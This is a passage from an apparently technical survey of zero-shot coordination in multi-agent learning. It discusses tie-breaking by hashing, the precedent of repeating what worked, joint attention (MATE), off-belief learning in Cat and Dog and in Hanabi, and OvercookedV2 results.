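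If each run is equally likely to learn either policy, a designer with $K$ policies has the one the hash favours with probability $1 - 2^{-K}$. Substituting this for $q$ in the earlier formula gives a predicted average cross-play score of $\frac{1}{2}(1 - 2^{1-K})^2$. The table compares this prediction with the measured averages, with standard deviations across the 20 hash seeds.

| Policies per designer ($K$) | Predicted score | Measured score |
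|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.03 ± 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.14 ± 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.48 ± 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.00 |

With one policy per designer, the hash makes no difference, so the top row shows ordinary other-play. Ten designers who split six to four between the two policies would average −0.03, because the average excludes pairings of a designer with itself. With eight or more policies each, the designers reached the optimum of 0.5. In a second game, where the players have different tasks, the average rose from 0.90 with one policy to 1.97 with 32.

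These games are very small, and the number of training runs a designer needs grows with the number of tied policies. If 100 tied policies were equally likely, a designer would need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding the one the hash ranks highest. The method can still work if training never produces some of the tied policies, but only if all the designers miss the same ones.

The choice of policy also depended on the hash seed. Only four of the 20 seeds led to repeating, which Treutlein and colleagues consider the more reasonable choice, and the other 16 led to switching. The cross-play score was the same in either case.

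### What the formal problem permits

The hash reintroduces the arbitrary co-adaptation that zero-shot coordination is meant to exclude. The designers succeed because they agreed on a seed, the size of the network and the range of its weights. Another seed could have led them all to the opposite convention.

The test for arbitrary co-adaptation is to have one designer remake every accidental choice, including the hash seed. If the true share of seeds that favour repeating is 4 in 20, two designers who draw their seeds separately would choose the same policy with probability $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$, and their expected return would fall from 0.5 to 0.18. Most of the original score therefore came from the shared seed.

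The label-free coordination game permits this because it hides the labels but does not restrict the learning rule. A rule can be any function from games to joint policies, including one with a fixed hash seed. Averaging over many games, which was supposed to stop the designers from settling on policies in advance, makes no difference. Treutlein and colleagues note that a rule is optimal for a collection of games only if it is optimal for each of them. A rule could even contain a separate arbitrary choice for every game and still get the highest possible score.

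The score also does not distinguish a reasonable tie-breaking rule from an arbitrary one. Designers who all repeat after a match because it seems natural get 0.5, and so do designers who all switch because a random network gave that record a larger number.

Ordinary cross-play tests can also miss the problem. Other-play with a hash passes them when the runs differ only in their training seeds, because every run uses the same hash seed. It could fail if two teams wrote their own implementations and chose their own hash seeds.

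The formal problem is still useful because it sets an upper limit on scores. Without shared labels, no common rule can score above the highest other-play value, even if the designers agreed on the rule arbitrarily. In the two-lever game, designers who could agree on a hash would score no higher than designers who independently thought of repeating.

Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the label-free coordination problem does not reflect the aims of zero-shot coordination, and that better algorithms for it would not advance those aims. They suggest replacing it with an informal version in which designers may share general ideas but not seeds, parameters or code.

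## Non-arbitrary tie-breaking: repeating what worked

Treutlein and colleagues object to arbitrary tie-breaking, but they would still let designers break ties using meta-conventions, provided these are plausible and non-arbitrary. A meta-convention is a general principle for choosing between conventions, stated without reference to a particular game. Their one example is to repeat actions on which the agents have already coordinated. This principle applies to any game with more than one round, whereas "pull lever 3" is a convention for a single game.

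In the two-lever game, this principle selects repeating over switching. An arbitrary hash scores just as well, so the case for repeating depends on whether designers who have never spoken would each arrive at the principle independently.

### Principles that apply to any game

The economists Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics (2008) had already described a similar arrangement in *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points*, where each player takes an unfamiliar game to a different consultant. Each consultant writes the game down with names of their own choosing and recommends a way to play. A recommendation must be a Nash equilibrium, give interchangeable options the same probability, and give interchangeable players the same advice. Several recommendations often meet these conditions, so the consultants need a "meta-norm", a principle not specific to the game, to select one.

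One of their examples closely resembles the ten-lever game. Two players each choose one of four objects. They both receive 12 dollars if they choose the same one, except that the fourth object pays $x$ dollars instead. Three recommendations meet the conditions:

- always choose the fourth object, for $x$ dollars each;
- choose at random among the other three, for an average of $12/3 = 4$ dollars;
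- choose each of the first three with probability $x/(12+3x)$ and otherwise the fourth, which on average pays less than either of the other two.

If the consultants share the meta-norm of recommending whatever is best for everyone, they all choose the fourth object when $x$ is above 4 and the random choice when it is below. Other-play selects the 0.9 lever for the same reason. This meta-norm is easy to share because it uses only the payoffs. But repeating and switching have the same expected return in the two-lever game, so the designers need a further principle to choose between them.

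### Simplicity and correlation

Treutlein and colleagues suggest that designers might share a natural bias towards simple policies, which would justify repeating. "Repeat" is simpler in one clear sense, because it identifies a single lever no matter how many there are, while "switch" does so only when there are exactly two.

A shared bias helps only if it affects what the designers' programs learn. In the two-lever experiment, other-play learned the two tied policies about equally often, so training did not clearly favor the simpler one. Designers who want the simpler policy would have to measure simplicity and select for it, and they may measure it differently. In a program that stores the last lever as a 0 or a 1, flipping the digit to switch levers is hardly more complicated than copying it to repeat.

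Their other suggestion is to choose the policy under which actions are more highly correlated. This can't mean the correlation between the two players' actions within a round, because it is the same for both policies. Either way, the players match half the time in the first round and three-quarters of the time in the second. The policies differ in how a player's second action relates to the first. Write $+1$ for one lever and $-1$ for the other. After a mismatch the players choose at random, so the average product of a player's two choices is

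$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for the repeating policy and $-\frac{1}{2}$ for the switching policy.

Repeating has the higher correlation, but the two relationships are equally strong. A player's first choice predicts the second equally well in either case, so a designer who measured only the strength of the relationship would still face a tie. The criterion amounts to a preference for sameness over difference, expressed in a form a program can calculate.

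### Precedent

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people coordinate without communicating by choosing focal points, options that stand out. The philosopher David Lewis built on this in *Convention* (1969) and treated precedent as a source of this salience. Once two players have chosen the same lever, it stands out because both know they succeeded with it. A zero-shot agent can't rely on a focal point like a New York landmark, but it can use this kind because the players create it during the episode.

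In the two-lever game, however, a match gives the players a way to identify each lever, because both pulled one and neither pulled the other. They still need a reason to prefer the one they pulled.

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden distinguished three forms of salience in 1994, and these suggest different answers about whether players will repeat a choice that worked. With primary salience, players do what comes to mind first. With secondary salience, they expect their partners to do so and choose the best response. Under both, players will repeat if repetition comes to mind first. With Schelling salience, players look for the rule most likely to produce coordination if both followed it. In the two-lever game taken alone, repeating and switching do equally well by that standard.

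*Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that people commonly form conventions with themselves to coordinate their behaviour over time, and that some of these consist of repeating an action because doing so improves the outcome. This gives some support to the idea that repetition comes naturally, since it is reasonable to expect a stranger to share a habit that people have even when no partner is involved. But the note also describes many of these personal patterns as arbitrary, so a common habit doesn't necessarily have a good reason behind it.

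Precedent can also be ambiguous. Lewis discusses two people whose telephone call is cut off. One of them should call back, but if both dial at once, neither gets through. Suppose Ann placed the original call last time and also called back, but this time Ben placed the original call. Ben should dial if the precedent was "the original caller calls back", but Ann should if it was "Ann calls back". Lewis concludes, "Our ambiguous precedent does not help us." *The Ambiguity of Precedent* (2012), which quotes this passage, notes that the new case resembles the old one in two respects, the person and the role, and that the two analogies fit equally well if both have the same weight. Repeating a lever avoids this problem only because nothing relevant changes between rounds.

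### The number of levers

Designers have to agree on a rule before they know the game, so they have reason to prefer a principle that works in many games. Repeating what worked does. Treutlein and colleagues analyse the two-round game with two levers and with ten. The other cases below come from simple arithmetic, not published results.

Let there be $k$ levers, with a reward of 1 for a match and $-1$ for a mismatch. After a match, suppose each player repeats with probability $r$ and otherwise chooses at random among the remaining $k-1$ levers. They match again with probability

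$$r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{k-1}.$$

This is highest either when both players always repeat or when both always switch. If both repeat, they always match. If both switch, they match with probability $1/(k-1)$, which is 1 with two levers, $\frac{1}{2}$ with three and $\frac{1}{9}$ with ten. The two options therefore tie only when there are two levers.

After a mismatch, the players have tried two levers and left $k-2$ untouched. With three or more levers, suppose each player chooses an untouched one with total probability $u$, spread evenly, and otherwise picks at random between the two they have tried. The probability of a match is

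$$\frac{(1-u)^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{k-2}.$$

The chance of matching is highest at one of the ends here too, where it is $\frac{1}{2}$ if both players choose from the tried pair and $1/(k-2)$ if both choose from the untried levers. With three levers, only one is untried, so both players can choose it and be certain to match. With four, the tried and untried pairs offer the same chance. With five or more, the tried pair is better.

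| Levers | Best after a match | Best after a mismatch | Expected return | Return if designers break the tie differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Repeat or switch | Choose at random | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 3 | Repeat | Take the untouched lever | 0.67 | No tie |
| 4 | Repeat | Tried pair or untried pair | −0.25 | −1.00 |
| 5 | Repeat | Tried pair | −0.40 | No tie |
| 10 | Repeat | Tried pair | −0.70 | No tie |

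"Repeat what worked" breaks the tie with two levers but not the tie with four, because the tie with four arises only when nothing has worked. A designer might reason that the players should stay with levers they have already singled out, or that they should avoid levers that have just failed. Both principles are plausible and general, but they select different pairs of levers. Designers can't choose between them by looking at other games either, because the first principle gives the wrong answer with three levers and the second gives the wrong answer with five.

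After a match, repeating is clearly a more general rule than switching. But generality doesn't rule out a mixed rule, "switch if there are exactly two levers and otherwise repeat", which also guarantees a second match with any number of levers. This rule's exception has no purpose, so the argument for repeating has to appeal to simplicity as well as generality.

Longer games also create new ties. Suppose two players with ten levers pick different levers in the first round, then both pick one of those two in the second. Both can also identify the other lever tried in the first round, so in the third round they could guarantee a match by both repeating their last choice or both switching to that other lever. Repeating still has an advantage because it is possible after every match, while switching this way is possible only after some.

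### Crawford, Haller and Boutilier

In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), the economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller had already studied how players without shared labels can create precedents in repeated coordination games where the players have identical preferences. They restricted players to "attainable" strategies, under which a player treats actions alike until something in the play has distinguished them, and players in indistinguishable positions follow the same strategy.

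Under this restriction, early rounds serve to make some actions recognisable as well as to earn rewards. In some of Haller and Crawford's examples, players use precedents as focal points to reach and maintain coordination. In others, players sometimes choose an action that is never better than some alternative, because it may generate a useful precedent.

For three actions, their solution is the one in the table. The players choose at random and repeat their choices if they match. Otherwise, both play the third action from then on. For two actions, the players choose at random until they match. Haller and Crawford write that the players can then maintain coordination either by repeating or "by alternating deterministically" between the two matching pairs. The 1990 paper therefore presented repeating and alternating as equally good ways to continue, which is the tie that Treutlein and colleagues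 later found in other-play.

Boutilier, in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, turned a similar idea into a planning algorithm in 1999. He starts from value iteration, which calculates what each state is worth from the value of the states that can follow it. But a state's value may depend on whether the agents have already learned to coordinate there. In the two-lever game, the next round is worth 1 to a pair that has just matched and will repeat, but 0 to a pair still choosing at random. Boutilier therefore adds the progress of the agents' coordination procedure to the state, so the agents can weigh what they lose while learning to coordinate against what they gain later. The programmer supplies this procedure, so the algorithm gives no independent reason to prefer repeating.

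### Whether repeating is itself a convention

The main objection to Haller and Crawford's approach is that players can maintain coordination only if they already share a convention about how to continue. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, make this argument with two players who have just matched for the first time. One may expect them to repeat the actions that matched, while the other expects them to alternate, and the match is consistent with both. After more rounds, the players can rule out some patterns, but any finite record still fits infinitely many others.

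Goyal and Janssen liken this to the philosophical problem of induction, with the further difficulty that the partner is also learning. They also cite the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's argument that a rational player has a reason to follow precedent only if the partner will follow it too. The partner is in the same position, so common knowledge of the precedent doesn't by itself give either player a reason to follow it.

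Assuming that players reason as a team doesn't help much. In team reasoning, each player works out which pair of strategies would be best for both and then does their own part. This works if there is only one best pair, as with three actions, but if there are several, the players may choose different ones. Goyal and Janssen report that in an infinitely repeated game this problem arises with two actions, with four, and with six or more. Haller and Crawford assume that the players arrive at the same optimal pair, but Goyal and Janssen reply that only a higher-level convention could justify this.

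Bayesian learning, in which players update probabilities as they observe their partner, has the same weakness. A player who assigns even a small initial probability to "the partner will always repeat" will become nearly certain of it after enough repeats. But a player who starts out certain that the partner has a particular nonzero chance of leaving the lever, the same in every round, learns nothing from seeing the partner stay. The pattern a player expects to continue therefore depends on the initial probabilities, and Goyal and Janssen argue that sharing suitable ones amounts to sharing a convention.

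General principles can also tie. Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics mention a case in which one unfamiliar label appears on two options and two other labels appear on one option each. The players could follow "choose a label that appears once" or "choose the label that appears twice." If both follow the same rule, they have two options to choose from and an even chance of matching. If they follow different rules, they never match.

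The best reply is to accept that rationality alone doesn't lead players to repeat what worked. Goyal and Janssen asked whether conventions can arise purely from individual reasoning, and concluded that some conventions must already exist to explain how others emerge. Zero-shot coordination doesn't require conventions to arise from individual reasoning alone. The designers may share a broad way of thinking, as long as they don't share an arbitrary choice.

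Repeating may pass this test if people tend to do it without having agreed to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts treat conventions as "up to us", not determined by human nature or by intrinsic features of the world. If the tendency to repeat successes came from human nature, it wouldn't be a convention in this sense. *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone* defends the related position in its title. If some patterns stand out to people, they can extend those patterns into the future without first proving that doing so is rational.

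A very weak shared tendency can be enough in a long game. Suppose a player gives a probability of only 10 per cent to the partner always repeating, and otherwise expects the partner to leave the lever with probability $\frac{1}{2}$ in each round. After ten repeats, the probability that the partner will always repeat has risen to

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times (1/2)^{10}} \approx 0.99.$$

This doesn't help in a two-round game, where the players have to rely on whatever tendency they bring with them.

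Whether separate designers or players would choose to repeat what worked is an empirical question. Blume and Gneezy tested how people learn in repeated coordination games, where the first round introduces distinctions that both players can use. *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* reports evidence of optimal learning when the experimenters limited both the cognitive demands and the information available. Complexity and irrelevant information hindered learning, and people didn't always use the optimal strategy even when there was only one. Researchers have since had language models play repeated lever games.

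Goyal and Janssen are right that repeating needs a shared starting point, but repeating is still less arbitrary than a hash. A designer who reconsiders what to do after a success has good reasons to choose repeating again, whereas drawing a new hash seed may reverse the answer.

### What makes it the same lever

To repeat an action, a player must be able to recognise it in the next round. The comparison with Harsanyi and Selten's procedure shows that this ability is an assumption about the game, which is easy to overlook when a lever stays in the same place.

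In the ten-lever game, that procedure counts shuffling only the second-round levers as a symmetry. Its format divides each player into separate agents, one for each possible history, and each agent has its own ten actions.

Under that symmetry, lever 3 in the first round is no more closely connected to lever 3 in the second than to any other second-round lever, so a policy that respects the symmetry can't repeat its earlier choice. Other-play avoids this problem because its relabellings apply to the whole episode.

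Goyal and Janssen adapt an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to make a similar point about language. One player calls the two actions TOP and BOTTOM, and the other calls them TOTTOM and BOP. TOTTOM means the top action until a certain time and the bottom action afterwards, and BOP means the reverse. If the players first match on the top action just before that time and both decide to stick to the same action, one plays TOP again and the other plays TOTTOM again. They mismatch because TOTTOM now means the bottom action, and each can accuse the other of switching.

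Nobody would choose such a language on purpose, but software can produce the same effect. Suppose a menu reorders its options after every step. An agent that records its last choice by position will pick a different item when it tries to repeat that choice. Two designers who both program their agents to "repeat what worked" could therefore fail to coordinate if one agent records positions and the other records items.

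The assumption is reasonable when actions correspond to lasting objects that both players can see. If the environment replaces two levers with two new buttons after the first round, the players cannot repeat their earlier choices. A rule that matched each lever to a button would be as arbitrary as choosing a button in advance.

Repeating does not require the players to use the same names for the levers, though. In the relabelled copy of the two-lever game, where players are rewarded for pulling levers with different numbers, two players who have just succeeded can each repeat their own lever and succeed again. Each player only needs to recognise the lever they pulled before.

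### The asymmetric lever game

In some games every optimal policy contains an arbitrary choice, so there is no acceptable way to break the tie. Treutlein and colleagues constructed one with three rounds and three levers for each player. In the first two rounds, the rewards are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where rows are the first player's levers and columns are the second player's. In the third round, the pair earns 1 if the first player pulls their third lever, whatever the second player does, and otherwise earns nothing. The players see each other's previous action throughout.

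The last round is easy, since the first player pulls the third lever and the pair earns 1. This round gives the players different roles. In the ordinary two-lever game the players are interchangeable, so neither designer can tell which one should switch levers after a mismatch. Here the designers can tell, because only one player has an extra task.

In the first round, the players can do no better than choose at random between the first two levers, for an expected reward of 0. If they match, they can repeat their choices. If they mismatch, one can switch while the other stays, which guarantees a match in the second round. The best total is therefore $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. Every optimal policy must specify which player switches, but either player works. If the designers choose different players, then after a mismatch both agents switch or both stay, and they mismatch again.

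Principles about roles don't settle which player should move. One designer might expect the player with the extra task to stay put because they have more to do. Another might expect that player to move because the game already makes them the more active player. Lewis's telephone callers face a similar problem when a call is cut off. In Oberlin, Ohio, where he grew up, the custom was for the original caller to call back. Everyone could tell the two roles apart, but they still needed the custom to know who should call back.

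Treutlein and colleagues would rather have the agents choose at random after a mismatch. Such a pair matches half the time in the second round after a mismatch, for a total of

$$0 + \left[\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0)\right] + 1 = 1.5.$$

This policy scores half a point less than the optimum, so other-play never learns it. It isn't among the tied policies, so no tie-breaking rule can select it and no optimal solution to the label-free coordination problem can include it.

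Giving up that half point does not raise the average in this game. Suppose the designers all repeat after a match, but each independently decides which player switches after a mismatch. Half of the pairs then average 2 and half average 1, so the overall average is also 1.5. Random choice does protect individual pairs from averaging only 1. It would help more if the first stage lasted longer, because two agents with incompatible fixed rules would keep mismatching, while two that choose at random would probably match soon and could then repeat.

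### Joint attention

Players need something to single out one option before they can repeat it. Benintendi and colleagues' joint-attention method, Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), is meant to do this by letting each agent see where its partner is looking.

Earlier work rewarded agents for looking at the same place during self-play. Benintendi and colleagues point out that agents trained together could get this reward by both staring at an arbitrary patch of background, a convention that a new partner wouldn't know. MATE therefore directs attention to objects that matter for the task.

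The method builds on other-play, so each agent trains with its own randomly relabelled view of the scene. At every step the following happens.

1. An agent receives a map of where its partner was looking one step earlier, translated into the agent's own view.
2. The agent chooses an action and produces an attention map of its own.
3. The training program uses an object detector to calculate what share $p_i(e)$ of agent $i$'s attention falls on each object $e$.
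4. It compares these shares with a target $q_j(e)$ based on where the partner $j$ goes on to look.

The target gives most weight to the object that the partner looks at now and less to those it reaches later. An object that the partner next looks at after $\delta(e)$ steps receives weight proportional to $\eta^{\delta(e)}$, where $\eta$ is below 1. Training then reduces

$$-\sum_e q_j(e)\,\log p_i(e),$$

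averaged over both agents and all steps, along with the usual loss for earning reward. The agent thus learns to look at the objects on which its partner is about to focus.

Benintendi and colleagues first test this in the Card Alignment Game. Two agents have to choose the same card out of five, and each sees the colours and positions in a different random order. They can point at cards for seven steps, and then each privately chooses one. The pair earns 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. No card stands out at the start, so the agents have to create a focal point during the episode.

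MATE had the highest cross-play score in this game, but the comparison is lopsided. As Benintendi and colleagues describe the game, an agent sees its own view of the cards and whether it is time to decide, but not where its partner is pointing. Without the attention map, two agents that ignore labels could match only one time in five.

If the agents could see each other's pointing, they could solve the game completely by using precedent. They would each point at a random card and stay there if they matched. After a mismatch, they would both choose among the three untouched cards. A second mismatch would leave one untouched card, which both could choose, so they would agree by the third step. In this game, joint attention helps mainly by letting the agents see what their partner is doing.

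The other two tests are more informative because the agents can also learn from each other's movements. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents on a 12-by-12 grid have 50 steps to collect eight apples, and they can pick up an apple only by loading it together. Both can see the whole grid, so an agent without an attention map can still watch where its partner is going. In the Overcooked V2 layout, only one agent sees the recipe, and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries. MATE had the highest cross-play score in both tests.

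The method requires much prior agreement. The designers must know the game's symmetries and have an object detector that identifies the relevant objects during training. Each agent also has to share its attention map in a form the other can read, so two firms would have to agree on a format before their robots interacted. The partners in these tests came from runs that differed only in their random seed, so they already had all of this in common.

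## Grounded policies: doing without conventions

Designers who can't agree on a convention can try a grounded policy, which uses only the literal information in a partner's action. This requirement is stricter than ignoring labels, because it also excludes agreed meanings that other-play permits, such as using a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues' 2021 paper on off-belief learning uses the original version of the cat-or-dog signalling game described earlier. In this version, a grounded policy is the best two strangers can do. The two animals are equally likely. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal too, or end the game and gain 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or stop and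 gain 0.5.

| Alice | Bob | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the light | Guesses, using the same code | 10 |
| Uses the light | Guesses, using the opposite code | −10 |
| Uses the light | Stops | 0.5 |
| Removes the barrier | Names the animal | 5 |
| Ends the game | Has no move | 1 |

"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good codes. Self-play finds one of them and earns 10, but two separately trained agents learn the same code only half the time, so they average 0. Removing the barrier lets the partner see the animal, and earns 5 with any partner who names what they see.

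If the codes match with probability $p$, signalling returns $10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$ on average. This exceeds the 5 she gets by paying to reveal the animal only when $p$ is above $\frac{3}{4}$, so Alice should pay unless she is at least 75 per cent sure that Bob reads the light as she does. Without any agreement, she can be only 50 per cent sure.

Other-play would also reveal the animal, but off-belief learning reaches this answer without a list of symmetries.

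### Off-belief learning

The method starts from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random, and computes a new policy $\pi_1$. At each decision, the agent does the following.

1. It takes its own history $\tau_i$ and works out how likely each possible hidden situation would be if everyone had followed $\pi_0$ up to now.
2. It calculates what each available action would earn in those situations if everyone followed $\pi_1$ from now on.
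3. It favours the actions with the highest expected return.

The first step is where agreed meanings disappear. Let $\tau$ be a complete account of the game so far, including everything hidden from the agent. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\tau \mid \tau_i, \pi_0) \;\propto\; P(\tau)\prod_t P(o_t \mid \tau)\,\pi_0(a_t \mid \tau),$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what its partner did. A random policy chooses $a_t$ with the same probability whatever the hidden situation is, so the last factor cancels. What remains is the evidence that the game itself guarantees.

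We can solve Cat and Dog by working backwards from the last move. If Bob sees only the light, he treats it as a random choice by Alice, so cat and dog remain equally likely. Guessing is then worth 0 and stopping is worth 0.5, so he stops. If he sees the animal, he names it. For Alice, using the light is therefore worth 0.5, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth $10 - 5 = 5$, so she removes the barrier.

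In this method, Alice expects Bob to act sensibly on what he sees, but Bob interprets her move as if she had acted at random. She therefore has a reason to show him things, but none to signal through her choice of action.

Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents with each method. In cross-play, self-play agents earned 10 when their codes matched and −10 when they didn't. Agents trained with one level of off-belief learning earned 5, both with their own partners and in cross-play.

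### Why there is only one answer

In self-play, how Bob should interpret the light depends on Alice's policy, and Alice's best policy depends on how Bob will interpret the light. Both codes are self-consistent in this sense. Off-belief learning removes the mutual dependence by fixing Bob's interpretation in advance.

The proof generalises the backward calculation. Histories only get longer, so one can work through them from last to first. The value of an action then depends on $\pi_0$, which is fixed, and on $\pi_1$ at later histories, which has already been computed. Two runs could still break ties differently, so the policy uses the exponential probabilities given earlier for expected return symmetries, with a small positive $\alpha$ and the expected return from the second step as $Q$. This gives tied actions equal probability. Once the designers fix $\pi_0$ and $\alpha$, exactly one policy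 satisfies the definition.

Even a unique solution can be arbitrary if the starting policy $\pi_0$ is arbitrary. Suppose $\pi_0$ turned the light on for cats and left it off for dogs. Bob would then read "on" as "cat", Alice would find that signalling earns 10, and every run would return that code. Designers who agreed on such a starting policy would have agreed on a convention, much as they would by sharing a hash seed. A random $\pi_0$ contains no code to pass on. Hu and colleagues prove that any starting policy that ignores private information leads to an optimal grounded policy as $\alpha$ approaches 0, so the exact choice among such policies doesn't matter.

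The theorem covers games in which players take turns. If they move simultaneously, neither has a past action to reinterpret, so in a one-step game off-belief learning is no different from self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the simultaneous moves and hiding the first move from the second player. The order can change the resulting policy, so the designers would have to agree on it.

This repair does badly in the ten-lever game for the same reason a strong entropy bonus does. To a player who treats the partner's pull as random, the nine levers worth 1 look slightly better than the one worth 0.9, so the pair chooses among the nine and scores $\frac{1}{9}$ on average. Treating past actions as random removes arbitrary meanings, but it doesn't help players choose the same option.

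### Adding inferences in a fixed order

Players who use only literal information miss much of what a partner's choices reveal. Off-belief learning can recover some of that information by repeating the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the new starting policy, so that each level interprets past actions as if the policy one level below had chosen them.

In Hanabi, a level 1 player gives hints because their literal content is useful. A level 2 player can therefore take a hint as a sign that the card matters. It can also learn from what a partner didn't do, since a partner who passes up an apparently good move probably knows a reason not to make it. Separate training runs add these inferences in the same order, because each level has one correct policy given the level below. Each level also scores at least as high in self-play as the one below, apart from a possible loss that vanishes as $\alpha$ approaches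 0.

In Cat and Dog, a level-1 Alice uses the light equally rarely for cats and for dogs, so with exact calculation, every level would reveal the animal. In practice, Hu and colleagues found that their runs began to diverge at higher levels. Some situations occurred so rarely in training that their estimates were noisy, and each level amplified the noise from the one below.

Larger games add another source of error because the beliefs can't be calculated exactly. In Hanabi, a neural network learns from games played with the lower policy to guess a player's hidden hand. During training, the program draws a hand from this network, simulates the next moves with it and learns from the result. The network has to guess hands in games played by the new policy, which may look nothing like those it learned from. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues deliberately made this problem worse by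 using a two-life version of Hanabi that didn't filter out impossible hands. The share of steps with a possible hand fell to 83 per cent, but it stayed above 99.5 per cent when they also trained the network on situations from the new policy's games.

### The difference from k-level reasoning

K-level reasoning, an older idea from behavioural game theory, also builds a sequence of policies starting from a random one. A level-$k$ agent learns the best response to a level-$(k-1)$ agent. It assumes that its partner played at level $k-1$ in the past and will continue to do so, whereas off-belief learning applies the lower-level policy only to past actions.

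This already matters at level 1. If Bob chooses at random among two guesses and stopping, he earns $(10 - 10 + 0.5)/3 \approx 0.17$ on average, even when he can see the animal. Removing the barrier for him is worth about $-4.83$, so a level-1 Alice ends the game for 1 point. Hu and colleagues tested cognitive hierarchies, a closely related method in which each level responds to a mixture of all the lower ones. Its level-1 agents also ended the game, and the higher levels moved directly to arbitrary light codes and never found the policy that earns 5.

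In Hanabi, the level-1 agents in Cui and colleagues' k-level hierarchy averaged under 4 points in self-play, compared with 20.92 for off-belief learning, because hints are of little use to a partner who will ignore them.

When Cui and colleagues trained the levels one after another, conventions returned at higher levels because each level adapted to the habits of one fixed partner. Level-5 agents averaged 22.77 points with the level-4 agents they had trained with, but 17.04 with level-4 agents from other runs. They lost all their lives in 0.4 per cent of games with the familiar partners and about 20 per cent with the unfamiliar ones.

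The parallel training described earlier largely fixed this, raising the cross-play score from 17.17 to 22.14. The final agent, which trained with every level, reached 23.29. To test whether a partner whose policy keeps changing is harder to read, Cui and colleagues also trained a network to guess hidden cards from a partner's play. It did worse when the partner's policy varied than when it was fixed.

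### What the levels learned in Hanabi

Off-belief learning held the cross-play record in Hanabi until the high-entropy method overtook it. Its results are still useful because they show the effect of adding inferences one level at a time. The table gives average scores with four kinds of partner: agents from other training runs at the same level, agents that rely on rank hints, agents that rely on colour hints, and a bot that imitates human games.

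| Level | Other runs | Rank-hint agents | Colour-hint agents | Human-imitating bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| 2 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| 3 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The first added level raises scores with every partner. Further levels keep raising scores with colour-hint agents but lower them with rank-hint agents, so the inferences added at later levels suit some partners better than others. With the human-imitating bot, most of the gain comes from level 2.

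To check whether level 1 was grounded, Hu and colleagues looked at what players knew about the cards they played. More than 60 per cent of the time, players knew both colour and rank. About another 28 per cent of the time, they knew only the rank, and the card was generally safe to play whatever its colour.

*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* measures reliance on conventions more directly. For every card played, it calculates the probability of failure from the cards in view and the literal meaning of the hints. It then subtracts the actual failure rate from the average prediction. This "convention gap" is 1.6 percentage points at level 1, 21.7 at level 5, and 26.2 for a sample of human players. A positive gap doesn't prove there is a convention, since a partner who tends to point at playable cards also produces one.

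Most of the distinctive human advantage comes from a rare kind of hint, in which a player points at one card to say something about another. When people played a card just after a colour hint to a different card, they beat the literal prediction by 61 percentage points, while level 5 beat it by 14. These players belong to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, and reasoning upwards from literal meaning apparently doesn't produce all of them.

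### What a grounded agent cannot learn from its partner

Off-belief learning discards what past actions conveyed, whether their meaning came from training or from the current episode. In the 16-round number game described earlier, Bob earns at least 13 points if he keeps track of Alice's code.

A level-1 Bob earns nothing. Alice may have chosen action A for the number 3 five times in a row, but he assumes she chooses at random and treats the pattern as coincidence. He thinks a guess would be right one time in four, so he stops every round. Higher levels do no better. Because Bob always stops, Alice's actions all earn the same and she chooses among them at random, so a level-2 Bob can't infer anything from them either. The players are in equilibrium, with a score of 0.

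The same step rules out repeating a lever that worked. To coordinate this way in the second round of the two-lever game, each player would have to expect the partner's next choice to depend on the previous one, but a player who treats the partner's moves as random can't expect that.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They write that people adapt to each other and introduce conventions within an episode, and that doing this requires fundamentally new methods.

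### Kitchens that require a code

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduces kitchens that test this kind of adaptation. It first shows that the original Overcooked was a poor test of conventions. On one layout, self-play agents averaged 163 points with their own partners and 59 with partners they had not trained with. Starting training episodes from a wider range of situations raised the score with new partners to 140, although each agent still trained only with its own partner. Many failures had therefore come from unfamiliar situations rather than conflicting conventions. However, the wider range included situations from games among the same ten agents that were later tested together, so designers working separately might gain less from this method.

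In the new kitchens, one cook sees the recipe and the other doesn't. The "grounded coordination" layouts extend the Cat and Dog game over multiple steps. The informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe but incurs a penalty, or try to signal the recipe without a penalty by placing ingredients on a counter. The "test-time protocol" layouts lack this button, but both cooks learn when a delivery was correct. Strangers can use that feedback to work out what each other's signals mean.

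The table shows average scores over ten training runs. The last method trains an agent to work with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

| Layout | Self-play, own partner | Self-play, strangers | Wider starts, strangers | Other-play, strangers | Population, strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded, ring | 164 | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
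| Test-time, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
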